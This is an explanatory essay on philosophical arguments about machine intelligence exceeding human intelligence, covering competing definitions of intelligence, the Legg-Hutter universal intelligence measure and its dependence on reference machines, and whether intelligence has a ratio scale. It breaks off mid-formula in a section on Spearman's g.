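# Philosophical arguments about intelligence greater than human

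## The claim that something could be more intelligent than any human

Since at least the 1960s, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have argued that something could be more intelligent than any human. The usual candidate is a machine, although some writers also consider people with altered brains. Forecasts of very rapid technical progress often start from this claim, as do warnings that people could lose control of what they build.

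Some people now make the claim about existing machines. In November 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI had mostly not been as smart as the smartest scientists at the start of the year, but that "now it's mostly smarter than them", according to Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists*. Whether that is true depends on what "mostly" means, which could be most scientists, most scientific tasks, or most attempts at one task.

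In this debate, an agent is anything that acts to reach goals, such as a crow, a chess program or a company. Its environment is whatever it acts on and gets information from, which for the chess program is only the board and the opponent's moves. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare such programs with one another or with people.

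### Why the claim is an extrapolation

The claim that something could be more intelligent than any human is an extrapolation, an inference from known cases to cases outside their range. Until recently, the only known cases of intelligence were people and other animals, all products of natural selection. The claim is about intelligence greater than that of the cleverest person who ever lived, and usually also about a different kind of system, which engineers built and which has no evolutionary history, childhood or biological body.

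A ranking of intelligence that runs from mouse to chimpanzee to human orders animals that exist, but it doesn't show whether the order continues beyond humans, or how far. Extrapolating from it is risky in the same way as extrapolating from a child's growth. A child who grows six centimetres a year between the ages of five and ten would be more than three metres tall at forty if that rate continued. The measurements from those five years don't show that growth will stop, and predicting that it will requires some knowledge of bones.

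Outperforming humans at one mental task does not show that a machine will do well at others. People who do well at one such task tend to do well at others, but Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the prospect of superintelligent machines, warns that these correlations may not hold in artificial systems. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could not follow a recipe or hold a conversation, as any human grandmaster can.

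Extrapolation can still be justified. Astronomers are justified in giving a temperature for the centre of the sun, which nobody has measured directly, because they have a theory that connects it to places they can measure. An argument for greater-than-human intelligence likewise needs a reason to expect the pattern to continue beyond the cases that suggested it. Existing AI systems help a little. Natural selection did not produce them, so extrapolation beyond evolved creatures no longer rests on animals and people alone. But whether these systems count as intelligent, and how intelligent they are, depends on what one means by the word.

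### Three definitions

The oldest definition still in common use comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine has to beat the best human at each activity, including the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation, rather than any single person. Read literally, no machine could meet this definition, because nothing can far surpass a careful child at noughts and crosses, where sound play always earns at least a draw. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, avoids the problem by requiring performance in every cognitive domain to be either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that no better performance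 is possible.

Good counted designing machines among the intellectual activities, and inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would design even better machines. He also thought it "fairly probable" that if someone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice the money. This was pure extrapolation, since neither kind of machine existed to base a price on. Good himself called his monograph speculative.

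Chalmers sets out three levels. "AI" in his usage is artificial intelligence at least as great as that of an average human. "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human, so roughly the upper half of humanity lies between the two. "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If I(x) stands for the intelligence of x, the condition is:

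I(AI++) − I(cleverest human) ≥ I(cleverest human) − I(mouse)

The comparison with a mouse makes the idea vivid, but it also requires more of the measure of intelligence. To say that a system has reached AI or AI+, one only needs to rank it against humans. AI++ also requires measuring distances, because one has to compare the distance between a human and a mouse with a distance in a range where nobody has observed anything. Chalmers also uses a different human standard from Good's. AI+ has to beat the most intelligent person on one overall measure, and it could do that while still losing to a specialist in her own field.

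The third definition is the one most often given for "superintelligence". In his 2014 book of that name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defined it as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". "Virtually all" allows for exceptions such as noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly. The definition doesn't specify whose interest decides which domains count, or whether "humans" means typical people or the best. Bostrom deliberately left open how such an intellect would be built and whether it would have conscious experience. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller 2025), a chapter on using AI to augment human thinking, quotes the definition and observes that accounts of this kind start from general human intelligence and treat superintelligence as more of the same. That is a fair description of the extrapolation, but the assumption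 that superintelligence would be more of the same needs an argument.

All three definitions assume that intelligence exists as a property and that different systems can be compared by it. Chalmers writes that the notions of AI+ and AI++ do not make sense without these assumptions. To simplify, he supposes that some measure assigns a value of intelligence to every system. He adds that running faster does not by itself make a system more intelligent. His argument concerns only behaviour, so he avoids the dispute about whether a machine really understands anything.

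Good and Bostrom assume less visibly that intelligence can be ranked, because they write of activities and domains, where comparison looks as easy as counting games won or proofs found. But Good's phrase "however clever" already implies an order of cleverness, and his next sentence has the intelligence of man "left far behind", which treats intelligence as a position along a line. Bostrom's wording requires less, since in principle one could check it domain by domain, though someone would still have to decide how large a lead counts as great in each. Calling the winner an intellect of a higher grade, rather than a bundle of separate skills, also requires supposing that its leads have something in common. Some researchers deny that any single property connects them. If they are right, the versions of the claim that need a total score face a serious problem, though others may still hold.

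### Four claims under one name

Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that owns a stake in OpenAI, told CNBC in 2026 that within a few years AI would overtake people in 70 to 80 per cent of fields, according to Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială*. He added that in many of these fields AI could become ten times better than an ordinary person, and that AI models would go on to design successors "exponentially" more intelligent than everyone. The forecast runs different claims together, and evidence for the first would do little to support the rest.

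The most modest claim, that machines are better than people at some tasks, has long been true. Good accepted that the computers of the early 1960s were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, and Erler and Müller give Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, as examples of superintelligence confined to a narrow domain. By late 2026 the examples extended well beyond games. Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (2026) reports that a Microsoft system that coordinates several AI agents correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 complex published cases, against 36 per cent for doctors who could consult textbooks and online sources. It also notes that the comparison left out the specialists who normally handle such cases. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports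 that Anthropic's model outperformed expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks.

A much stronger claim is that a machine is better than people at every task. A single task that people do better would refute it, and in late 2026 there were still possible examples. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's own agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of a finished model. These rates don't compare the agents with people, so they count against the claim only if the company's engineers do better, which is reasonable to assume. The claim also depends on which tasks count. Proving theorems does, but it is unclear whether comforting a frightened patient does.

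Inferring that a machine is better than humans at all tasks because it is better at some is probably the most common error in this area. The inference comes naturally because people who do brilliantly in one field often do have wider ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject it for machines. They expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, and hold that excellent performance on one type of task, even an IQ test, does not warrant belief in broader capacities. They also hold that a system's odd mistakes do not by themselves prove that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. A critic who finds one task that a machine fails has therefore refuted the claim that it is better at all tasks, but not yet the claim that it is more intelligent.

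Son has claimed more than once that machines will be many times more intelligent than humans. *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) reports that he spoke in 2024 of superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than a human. In a later interview, which appeared in Chinese as 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, he spoke of AI a thousand times smarter, however one defines it. But the multiple depends on the definition. If intelligence is measured by the share of cases solved, and doctors diagnose 36 per cent correctly, no machine can do even three times as well. If it is measured by speed, a machine that finishes in one second a task that takes a person seventeen minutes is about a thousand times better, though Chalmers would not count that as intelligence. On a logarithmic measure, where every tenfold gain counts as one step, a factor of a thousand is three steps. "Twice as much"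 has a fixed meaning only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as length does. Until somebody produces such a scale for intelligence, a figure like Son's reflects little more than his confidence.

The last claim is that intelligence could be unlimited. This could mean that every possible system has a possible superior, as every whole number has a larger one. It could also mean that some single system has no limits at all, but this does not follow from the first meaning, since no whole number is infinite. Chalmers describes an idealised process in which intelligence passes every finite level within a finite time, but adds that the accepted laws of physics would stop it. He still thinks it unlikely that human processing comes close to what physics permits. Arbital makes the same point with a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a fireproof suit to protect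 anyone. A proof that intelligence has a limit would therefore refute the claim that it could be unlimited, but not the claim that it could be far above ours, unless the proof also showed that the limit is low.

In other cases too, one of the four claims can be true while another is false. A machine slightly better than the best person at everything would satisfy "better at all tasks" without being many times better by any measure. A machine with a very high average score might still fail at a few things that any child can do. Altman's "mostly smarter" falls somewhere between "some tasks" and "all tasks", but we would need to know which tasks and which scientists are being compared to say where.

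### The questions to settle

A reader can judge a claim such as "machines will be far more intelligent than any person" by breaking it into smaller questions. Their order matters because the answer to an early question can make a later one meaningless. For example, if intelligence has no scale, it makes no sense to ask how far up the scale the limits lie.

1. What does "intelligent" mean in this sentence? It may refer to skill at particular tasks, or to the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments.
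2. Is that property a single quantity, and does it have the kind of scale that "far more" requires?
3. Which people set the mark? An average person, the best expert and a large organisation with good tools are very different opponents.
4. Does the way evolution produced human intelligence give any reason to expect room above it?
5. Are there truths or concepts that no human mind could ever grasp and that some other mind could?
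6. Which limits bind any intelligence whatever, and do they lie near the human level or a long way above it?
7. If a machine came to exceed people slightly, would machines that exceed them greatly follow?
8. How much power over the world would the extra intelligence bring?
9. Would a more intelligent system also have better aims?

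## Choosing a definition of intelligence

Anyone who claims that machines will be far more intelligent than people first has to say what "intelligent" means. *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, mentions 71 definitions that the AI researcher Shane Legg once compiled. The choice among them hardly matters in everyday life, since under most of them a person is more intelligent than a dog and a dog is more intelligent than a fly. But they give different results for unfamiliar cases, such as a machine more intelligent than any person.

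A useful definition of intelligence for these arguments has to apply to things that aren't human, or no machine could satisfy it. It also has to allow for intelligence above the human level, or the claim that such intelligence is possible would be false by definition. And it should give plausible results for odd cases, such as a machine that looks up all its answers in a stored table, a company, or natural selection, which produced the eye without foresight.

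### Turing's test and the observer

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The computer does well if the judge can't reliably tell.

Philosophers disagree about what passing the Turing test would show, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* sets out three readings. Behaviourists hold that thinking is just behaving as if one thinks, so a machine that passes does think. Others treat passing as evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking person's brain, though this evidence could mislead. The "response-dependence" reading is that a machine thinks if people who take part in the test react to it as a thinker.

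The philosopher Diane Proudfoot defends this last reading in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (2020), arguing that the standard interpretations of the game are mistaken. She draws on a 1948 paper in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether an object is intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the object's properties (quoted in *Turing and Free Will*). Colour is similar on one account, which holds that a tomato is red if it looks red to ordinary people in ordinary light, so its redness depends partly on the tomato and partly on their eyes. Turing was also inclined to say that a machine had originated something if it did something interesting that people had not anticipated. An observer who could predict the machine's every move might therefore deny it credit that a less informed observer would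 give.

Whichever reading is right, the test is a poor guide to intelligence above the human level. The best a machine can do is pass for a person, so a machine much more capable than people has to hide its ability. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that it would have to pretend to be bad at arithmetic and fake typing errors. They also mention a human contestant whom judges took for a machine, because one judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Proudfoot's reading allows slightly more scope for recognizing greater intelligence, since people could react to a machine as cleverer than themselves. But if its reasoning were so far beyond them that its answers looked like noise, it would not count as intelligent on this reading, whatever it achieved.

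### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Marcus Hutter, also an AI researcher, wanted a definition that did not refer to people. They collected definitions from psychologists and computer scientists, and took the common core to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined this ability mathematically.

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward, which shows how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. A more intelligent player would also keep count of the results and change the guess if the coins turned out to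 be biased. They think that almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

An agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which in mathematical terms is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each possible action.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
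- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
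- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

Legg and Hutter need weights because there are infinitely many environments, so they cannot take a plain average. They give simple environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. An intelligence test that marks 10 as correct therefore rewards a preference for simplicity.

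*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is reasonable, because a preference for simple hypotheses helps an agent in a simple world, and the formula gives simple worlds the most weight by assumption.

The formula applies to anything that takes in information and acts on it. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns a high reward only in chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. It scores below a basic learning program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. This program would lose every game of chess, but it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but they suggest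 that a person's score might not be high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience, weights each by its simplicity, works out all the possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, because no program can calculate K for every environment. The definition therefore sets an upper limit on intelligence, but it doesn't by itself show how far below that limit people are.

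Some critics think that rewards are the wrong starting point. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the AI developer Goertzel (2015) contrasts the reward-maximising picture with the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who see intelligence as a process in which a system reorganises itself and outgrows its earlier form while its surroundings change with it. This describes a person who gives up one ambition for another reasonably well, but it is much harder to turn into a ranking, which is needed to claim that one thing is more intelligent than another.

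### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on its language. A task that takes one line in a language with the right built-in command may take a hundred lines in another. K and the weights therefore depend on the choice of reference machine.

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. Agent P does well in A and badly in B, while agent Q does moderately well in A and perfectly in B. On the first reference machine, K(A) is 2 and K(B) is 5, so A has a weight of 2^(−2), or 0.25, and B has a weight of 2^(−5), or about 0.031. On the second reference machine, K(A) is 5 and K(B) is 2.

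| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

P's score on the first machine is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.031 × 0.1, or about 0.23, and the same calculation gives the other scores. Although the agents themselves are unchanged, P is more intelligent than Q on one machine, and Q is about five times as intelligent as P on the other.

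A well-known theorem shows that changing the reference machine changes K by no more than the length of a translation program. This is because any general-purpose computer can use such a program to simulate any other. But in the example a change of three bits was enough to reverse the order, and translation programs between real computer languages are usually much longer. A translation program of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of 2^100, which is more than 10^30.

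Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's intelligence score can depend on the choice of measure. Their proof uses AIXI, built with one reference machine, and an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. If the measure gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Similarly, any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, can score almost as high as possible on some suitable measure. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence scores of this kind are "entirely subjective", although Hutter was one of the two people who had proposed the score.

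The natural defence is that nobody would choose such a peculiar machine. Leike and Hutter call the machines in two of their constructions unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already suggested allowing only simple reference machines. They found that the ranking of their simple example agents did not depend much on which natural machine was used, and they expected, without offering a proof, that the effect would also be minor for highly intelligent agents.

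This defence needs a definition of "natural" as well. The researcher Markus Müller tried to define it by how easily general-purpose machines can simulate each other, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines that have short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but Leike and Hutter observe that somebody still has to choose the standard.

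Leike and Hutter prove that, across all the environments a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the move that the apparently weaker one makes and punishes the other's. Comparing agents this way, without weighting the environments, therefore never ranks one agent as more intelligent than another.

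The definition is still useful despite these results. It can show that one agent beats another under many reasonable choices of weights, and any practical test has to choose some weights anyway. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness set out to build such a test by approximating the score. But the results do undermine precise claims such as "this system is 40 per cent more intelligent than that one". A claim about goals achieved across many environments is hard to assess without knowing which environments were included and how much each one counts.

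### Counting what the system used

Legg and Hutter's score takes no account of the computing power behind it. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it should. In 2008 he described a quantity called optimisation power, which is the ability to steer events towards outcomes that one prefers. To measure it, as *Measuring Optimization Power* explains, one lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by the system's preferences, and counts how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. The smaller this share, the greater the power, and it is convenient to express the result in bits:

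power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

If a delivery firm could arrange its round in 1,024 ways and its planner finds one of the best four, the planner has hit a target that makes up 1/256 of the possibilities, which equals eight bits.

*Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a summary of one of Yudkowsky's posts, reports that he defines intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into making the system. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted this definition in an essay on the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. They liked it partly because it makes no reference to human beings. The definition also separates cleverness from sheer effort, since a planner that finds a good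 route by reasoning seems more intelligent than one that finds it by trying every route.

Dividing bits by resources has odd results, however. A system that achieves 20 bits with ten units of resources gets a ratio of 2, while one that achieves 12 bits with two units gets a ratio of 6, so the system that achieves less counts as more intelligent. The ratio can also vary for a single system. Blind guessing needs about 1,000 tries on average to achieve ten bits and about a million to achieve twenty, because each extra bit halves the size of the target. A blind guesser's ratio therefore falls sharply as the problems it solves get harder. The ratio makes sense only when both systems face the same problem or have the same budget.

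It is also unclear what counts as a resource. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* proposed that something is a resource only if spending it means giving up some other use of it, so what counts as a resource would depend on what the agent ultimately wants. Legg and Hutter reject building efficiency into the definition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make us think it more intelligent.

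In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two students get the same mark in Italian, one after 50 hours of study and the other after 500, the first seems to have learned more efficiently. But if she already spoke Spanish, that would explain part of the difference.

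For Chollet, skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can increase a program's skill by giving it more training data. A program that has practised on millions of software problems may write better software than any engineer and still be slow to learn anything new. This is a serious obstacle to inferring superhuman intelligence from high benchmark scores. It does not rule out superhuman intelligence in principle, since a machine could learn more from the same experience than any person does. There is probably a limit to how much any learner can get from a given experience, though. For example, three tosses of a coin don't contain enough information to show exactly how biased it is.

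Legg and Hutter's score already partly reflects how quickly an agent learns, because a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning. But an agent with the right knowledge built in loses no points on their measure, whereas Chollet would discount that knowledge.

### Prediction

The success of language models has drawn attention to an older idea that intelligence is mostly prediction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, defends a broad version of it in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), where he treats prediction as fundamental to brains and to life. On this view, non-human intelligence is ordinary, since even a bacterium that moves towards food is acting on a very simple prediction.

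Prediction is easier to measure than most of the alternatives. A program that predicts a text well can also compress it, because it only has to store what it failed to predict. Legg and Hutter describe Matt Mahoney's proposal to use text compression as a test of machine intelligence. When they wrote, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English, while people, who can draw on their knowledge of the world, needed about 1 bit. The test puts people and machines on the same scale, and a machine that needed less than 1 bit would score above people.

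The scale has an upper limit because some things are unpredictable. Nobody can call a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time in the long run, and no reader can fully predict what a novelist will write next. The limit depends on what is being predicted, so there is no single figure for the highest possible intelligence.

A more serious objection is that predicting well and acting well are different. Legg and Hutter remark that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". A weather service can forecast a storm perfectly without knowing how to respond. Legg and Hutter also note that a young child knows a great deal about how to deal with the world, but hardly any of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia. Choosing an action does mean predicting its consequences, as a supporter can answer, but an agent must also decide which consequences to compare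 and have some preference between them, and prediction supplies neither.

### Understanding and the right inner process

The definitions so far describe what a system does, and some philosophers think they leave out the most important part, which is understanding. In 1980 John Searle asked his readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers to the questions. The people outside believe that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man still understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

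A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. It is hard to say whether Searle is right, because a rule book that worked would be enormous, and our intuitions about what it would be like to have memorised one are not very reliable.

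Ned Block's 1981 argument is more directly about intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever the judge types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line. It would pass Turing's test without working anything out, and Block concluded that it had no intelligence of its own. His objection was narrower than Searle's because it concerned only how this machine produced its answers. Block thought a machine that reached the same answers by reasoning could still be intelligent.

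Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many texts. If sensible English carries about one bit per character, there are roughly 2^1000, or 10^301, sensible texts of 1,000 characters, the length of a longish paragraph. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But Block needed the machine only to be logically possible, since a definition should hold for imaginary cases too.

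Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. If an agent can solve a huge range of problems in a wide variety of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They reply to Searle that if understanding makes a measurable difference to performance, their score will reflect it, and if it makes none, it has no practical importance. Leike and Hutter later made the point about tables precise, using a version of the score that gives later rewards less weight. A machine with a finite table of AIXI's first moves can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score, because the rewards after those moves add little to it. Others have tried to exclude the table while still relying on tests. The computer scientist David Dowe suggested also requiring the machine to hold its knowledge in compressed form, which would exclude a table of ready answers.

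Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour alone, which is sensible if the aim is to predict how the world will change. A machine that designs better machines will have the same effect on events whether or not Searle would say it understands engineering.

Leaving inner processes out of the definition limits what the conclusion can support. If a machine exceeds everyone in Chalmers's sense, it does not follow that it has experiences, deserves moral consideration, or is admirable. Inner processes can also matter to someone interested only in behaviour, because people observe a system on a limited number of tasks and want to know how it will do on others. A machine that works out its answers may well cope with a new question, but one that retrieves them from a table will fail on any question the table does not contain. Inner processes are therefore still among the best evidence about how a system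 will behave in untried cases.

### A stored table, a company and natural selection

The definitions give very different answers about the three odd cases.

| Definition | Machine with a stored table | Company | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing Turing's test | Intelligent | Passes if an employee types the answers | Cannot take the test |
| Achieving goals across environments (Legg and Hutter) | Can come close to the maximum | Intelligent to some degree | Unclear, since it has no goals or observations |
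| Optimisation power per unit of resources (Yudkowsky) | Almost none, given the size of the table | Depends on whether employees count as resources | Powerful but unintelligent |
| Efficiency at acquiring skills (Chollet) | None, since it never learns | Some, since it can move into new trades | Very little, since improvements take generations |
| Prediction (Agüera y Arcas) | High, but only for what the table covers | Some, in forecasts of sales and prices | None itself, though it produced organisms that predict |
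| The right inner process (Searle, Block) | None | Disputed | None |

Natural selection is the most instructive of the three. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the matter in an eye would produce an eye, so natural selection has a great deal of optimisation power if one ranks outcomes by reproductive success. But it needed an immense number of organisms and hundreds of millions of years, and Yudkowsky concludes that it is stupid by human standards. That seems right, and it supports taking resources into account when defining intelligence. The judgement also depends heavily on whose goals one uses. Legg and Hutter observe that if the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

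Large companies design aircraft and run national telephone networks, which no individual could do. If achieving goals is enough for intelligence, something more intelligent than any single person may have existed for a long time. Anyone who finds this absurd probably has a further condition in mind, such as a single mind or a single stream of thought, and should add it to the definition before applying it to machines.

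No definition of intelligence is best for every purpose, and there is no need to choose just one. Someone who wants to know what machines will be able to bring about needs a definition based on goals, with a list of the environments that matter. Chollet's definition is more useful for judging whether a machine's success will carry over to new tasks. Neither definition helps determine whether a machine has a mind.

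### Changing the definition halfway

The most common error in arguments about greater intelligence is to start with one definition and finish with another. Muehlhauser and Salamon's essay contains a small example. They defined intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources, then listed greater computational resources among the advantages an AI would have over people. In the comments on *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon Intelligence Explosion*, a reader pointed out that more computing power increases optimisation power, but not intelligence as they had defined it. Extra hardware would make a system less intelligent by their definition if its optimisation power grew more slowly than its resources.

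Arguments about machine intelligence often change the meaning of "intelligent" partway through. For example, someone might argue that machines already beat experts at diagnosis and programming, so they are becoming more intelligent than us, and that the more intelligent party usually gets its way, so machines will get theirs. Here "intelligent" first means skilled at certain tasks, then able to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, including those that contain opponents. Benchmarks support the claim about skill, and human history may support the claim about who gets their way, but the argument doesn't show that machines with the skill also have the broader ability.

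Some sceptics also change their definition of intelligence partway through an argument. They argue that a machine only manipulates symbols, so it isn't really intelligent, so it will never outperform people at science. They first use "intelligent" to mean having understanding, in Searle's sense, but their conclusion is about performance. Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that a system without understanding could perform as well as a person, so it cannot show that such a system would perform worse.

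A reader can catch the error by replacing the word "intelligent" with its full definition wherever it appears and checking whether each sentence is still true. In the argument about diagnosis, the second premise becomes "the party that is better at diagnosis and programming usually gets its way", which few people would believe. It also helps to watch for a change in wording, from "intelligent" to "capable" or "powerful", and for a change in the kind of evidence, such as from test scores to wars and empires. Another check is to apply each premise to Block's machine. If the machine satisfies one premise but not the next, the meaning of "intelligent" has probably changed between them.

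An argument that fails this check may still be repairable by replacing the word "intelligence" with the name of a specific ability. Goertzel credits Chalmers with showing that the case for machines rapidly exceeding people does not need a precise concept of intelligence. Intelligence could be a confused mixture of abilities, as long as some of the important ones can keep improving as technology improves. Muehlhauser and Salamon, for example, could have said that more computing power would make an AI better at getting the outcomes it prefers. That claim is plausible, and it is the one their warning needed.

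## Checking whether intelligence is a single quantity

Someone who has defined intelligence can still misuse the word "more". Saying that a machine is more intelligent than any person requires only an order in which the machine ranks above every person. Saying that it is ten times as intelligent as any person also requires a ratio scale, which is a scale with a true zero, and nobody has produced one for intelligence.

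### Orders and scales

An order has to be consistent. If A is more intelligent than B, and B is more intelligent than C, then A must be more intelligent than C. Some natural ways of comparing systems fail this test. Suppose we call one system more intelligent than another if it does better on most tasks, and three systems get these scores:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
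| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. If the system that wins most tasks is the more intelligent one, then A is more intelligent than B, B than C, and C than A, so the rule can't rank them. This can't happen with only two systems, but the claim that intelligence rises from mouse to human to machine involves three.

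Even a consistent ranking doesn't show how far apart the ranked items are. The newsletter Notes from the Circus illustrates this with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which others they can scratch. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard as corundum. A scale that gives only the order is called an ordinal scale. Celsius is an interval scale, which also lets us compare differences. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is twice a rise from 10 to 15, and this remains true when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water.

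Chalmers defines a superintelligence as a machine at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Comparing these distances requires at least an interval scale. Suppose a mouse scores 10, the cleverest human 100 and a machine 180. The machine is not superintelligent, because it is 80 points above the human, while the human is 90 above the mouse. If the scores are only ordinal, we may square them all, since squaring keeps their order. The scores become 100, 10,000 and 32,400. The machine is now 22,400 points above the human, while the human is 9,900 above the mouse, so the machine counts as superintelligent even though it hasn't changed.

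IQ doesn't provide the missing scale, because a score shows only how far a person is from the average of a reference group, which is set at 100. Someone who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70, because the scale has no true zero. Notes from the Circus summarises a more general complaint by the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that psychologists had started to assign numbers to mental abilities without first checking whether those abilities have the structure of a true quantity. In such a quantity, larger amounts are made up of smaller ones, as a two-metre plank is as long as two one-metre planks end to end.

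This complaint doesn't rule out a ratio scale for intelligence. Combining two cups of water at 40 degrees doesn't make a jug of water at 80 degrees, yet physicists eventually found a temperature scale with a true zero. They found it by developing a theory of heat, and a good enough theory of intelligence might lead to a ratio scale too.

### The factor behind human test scores

The best evidence that human intelligence is something like a single quantity comes from test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children's results on different mental tests went together, so that a child with a high score on one usually had high scores on the rest. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many different sets of tests and many countries. Spearman explained it by a general factor, now called g. On his account, a person's score on a test has two parts:

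score = λ × g + s

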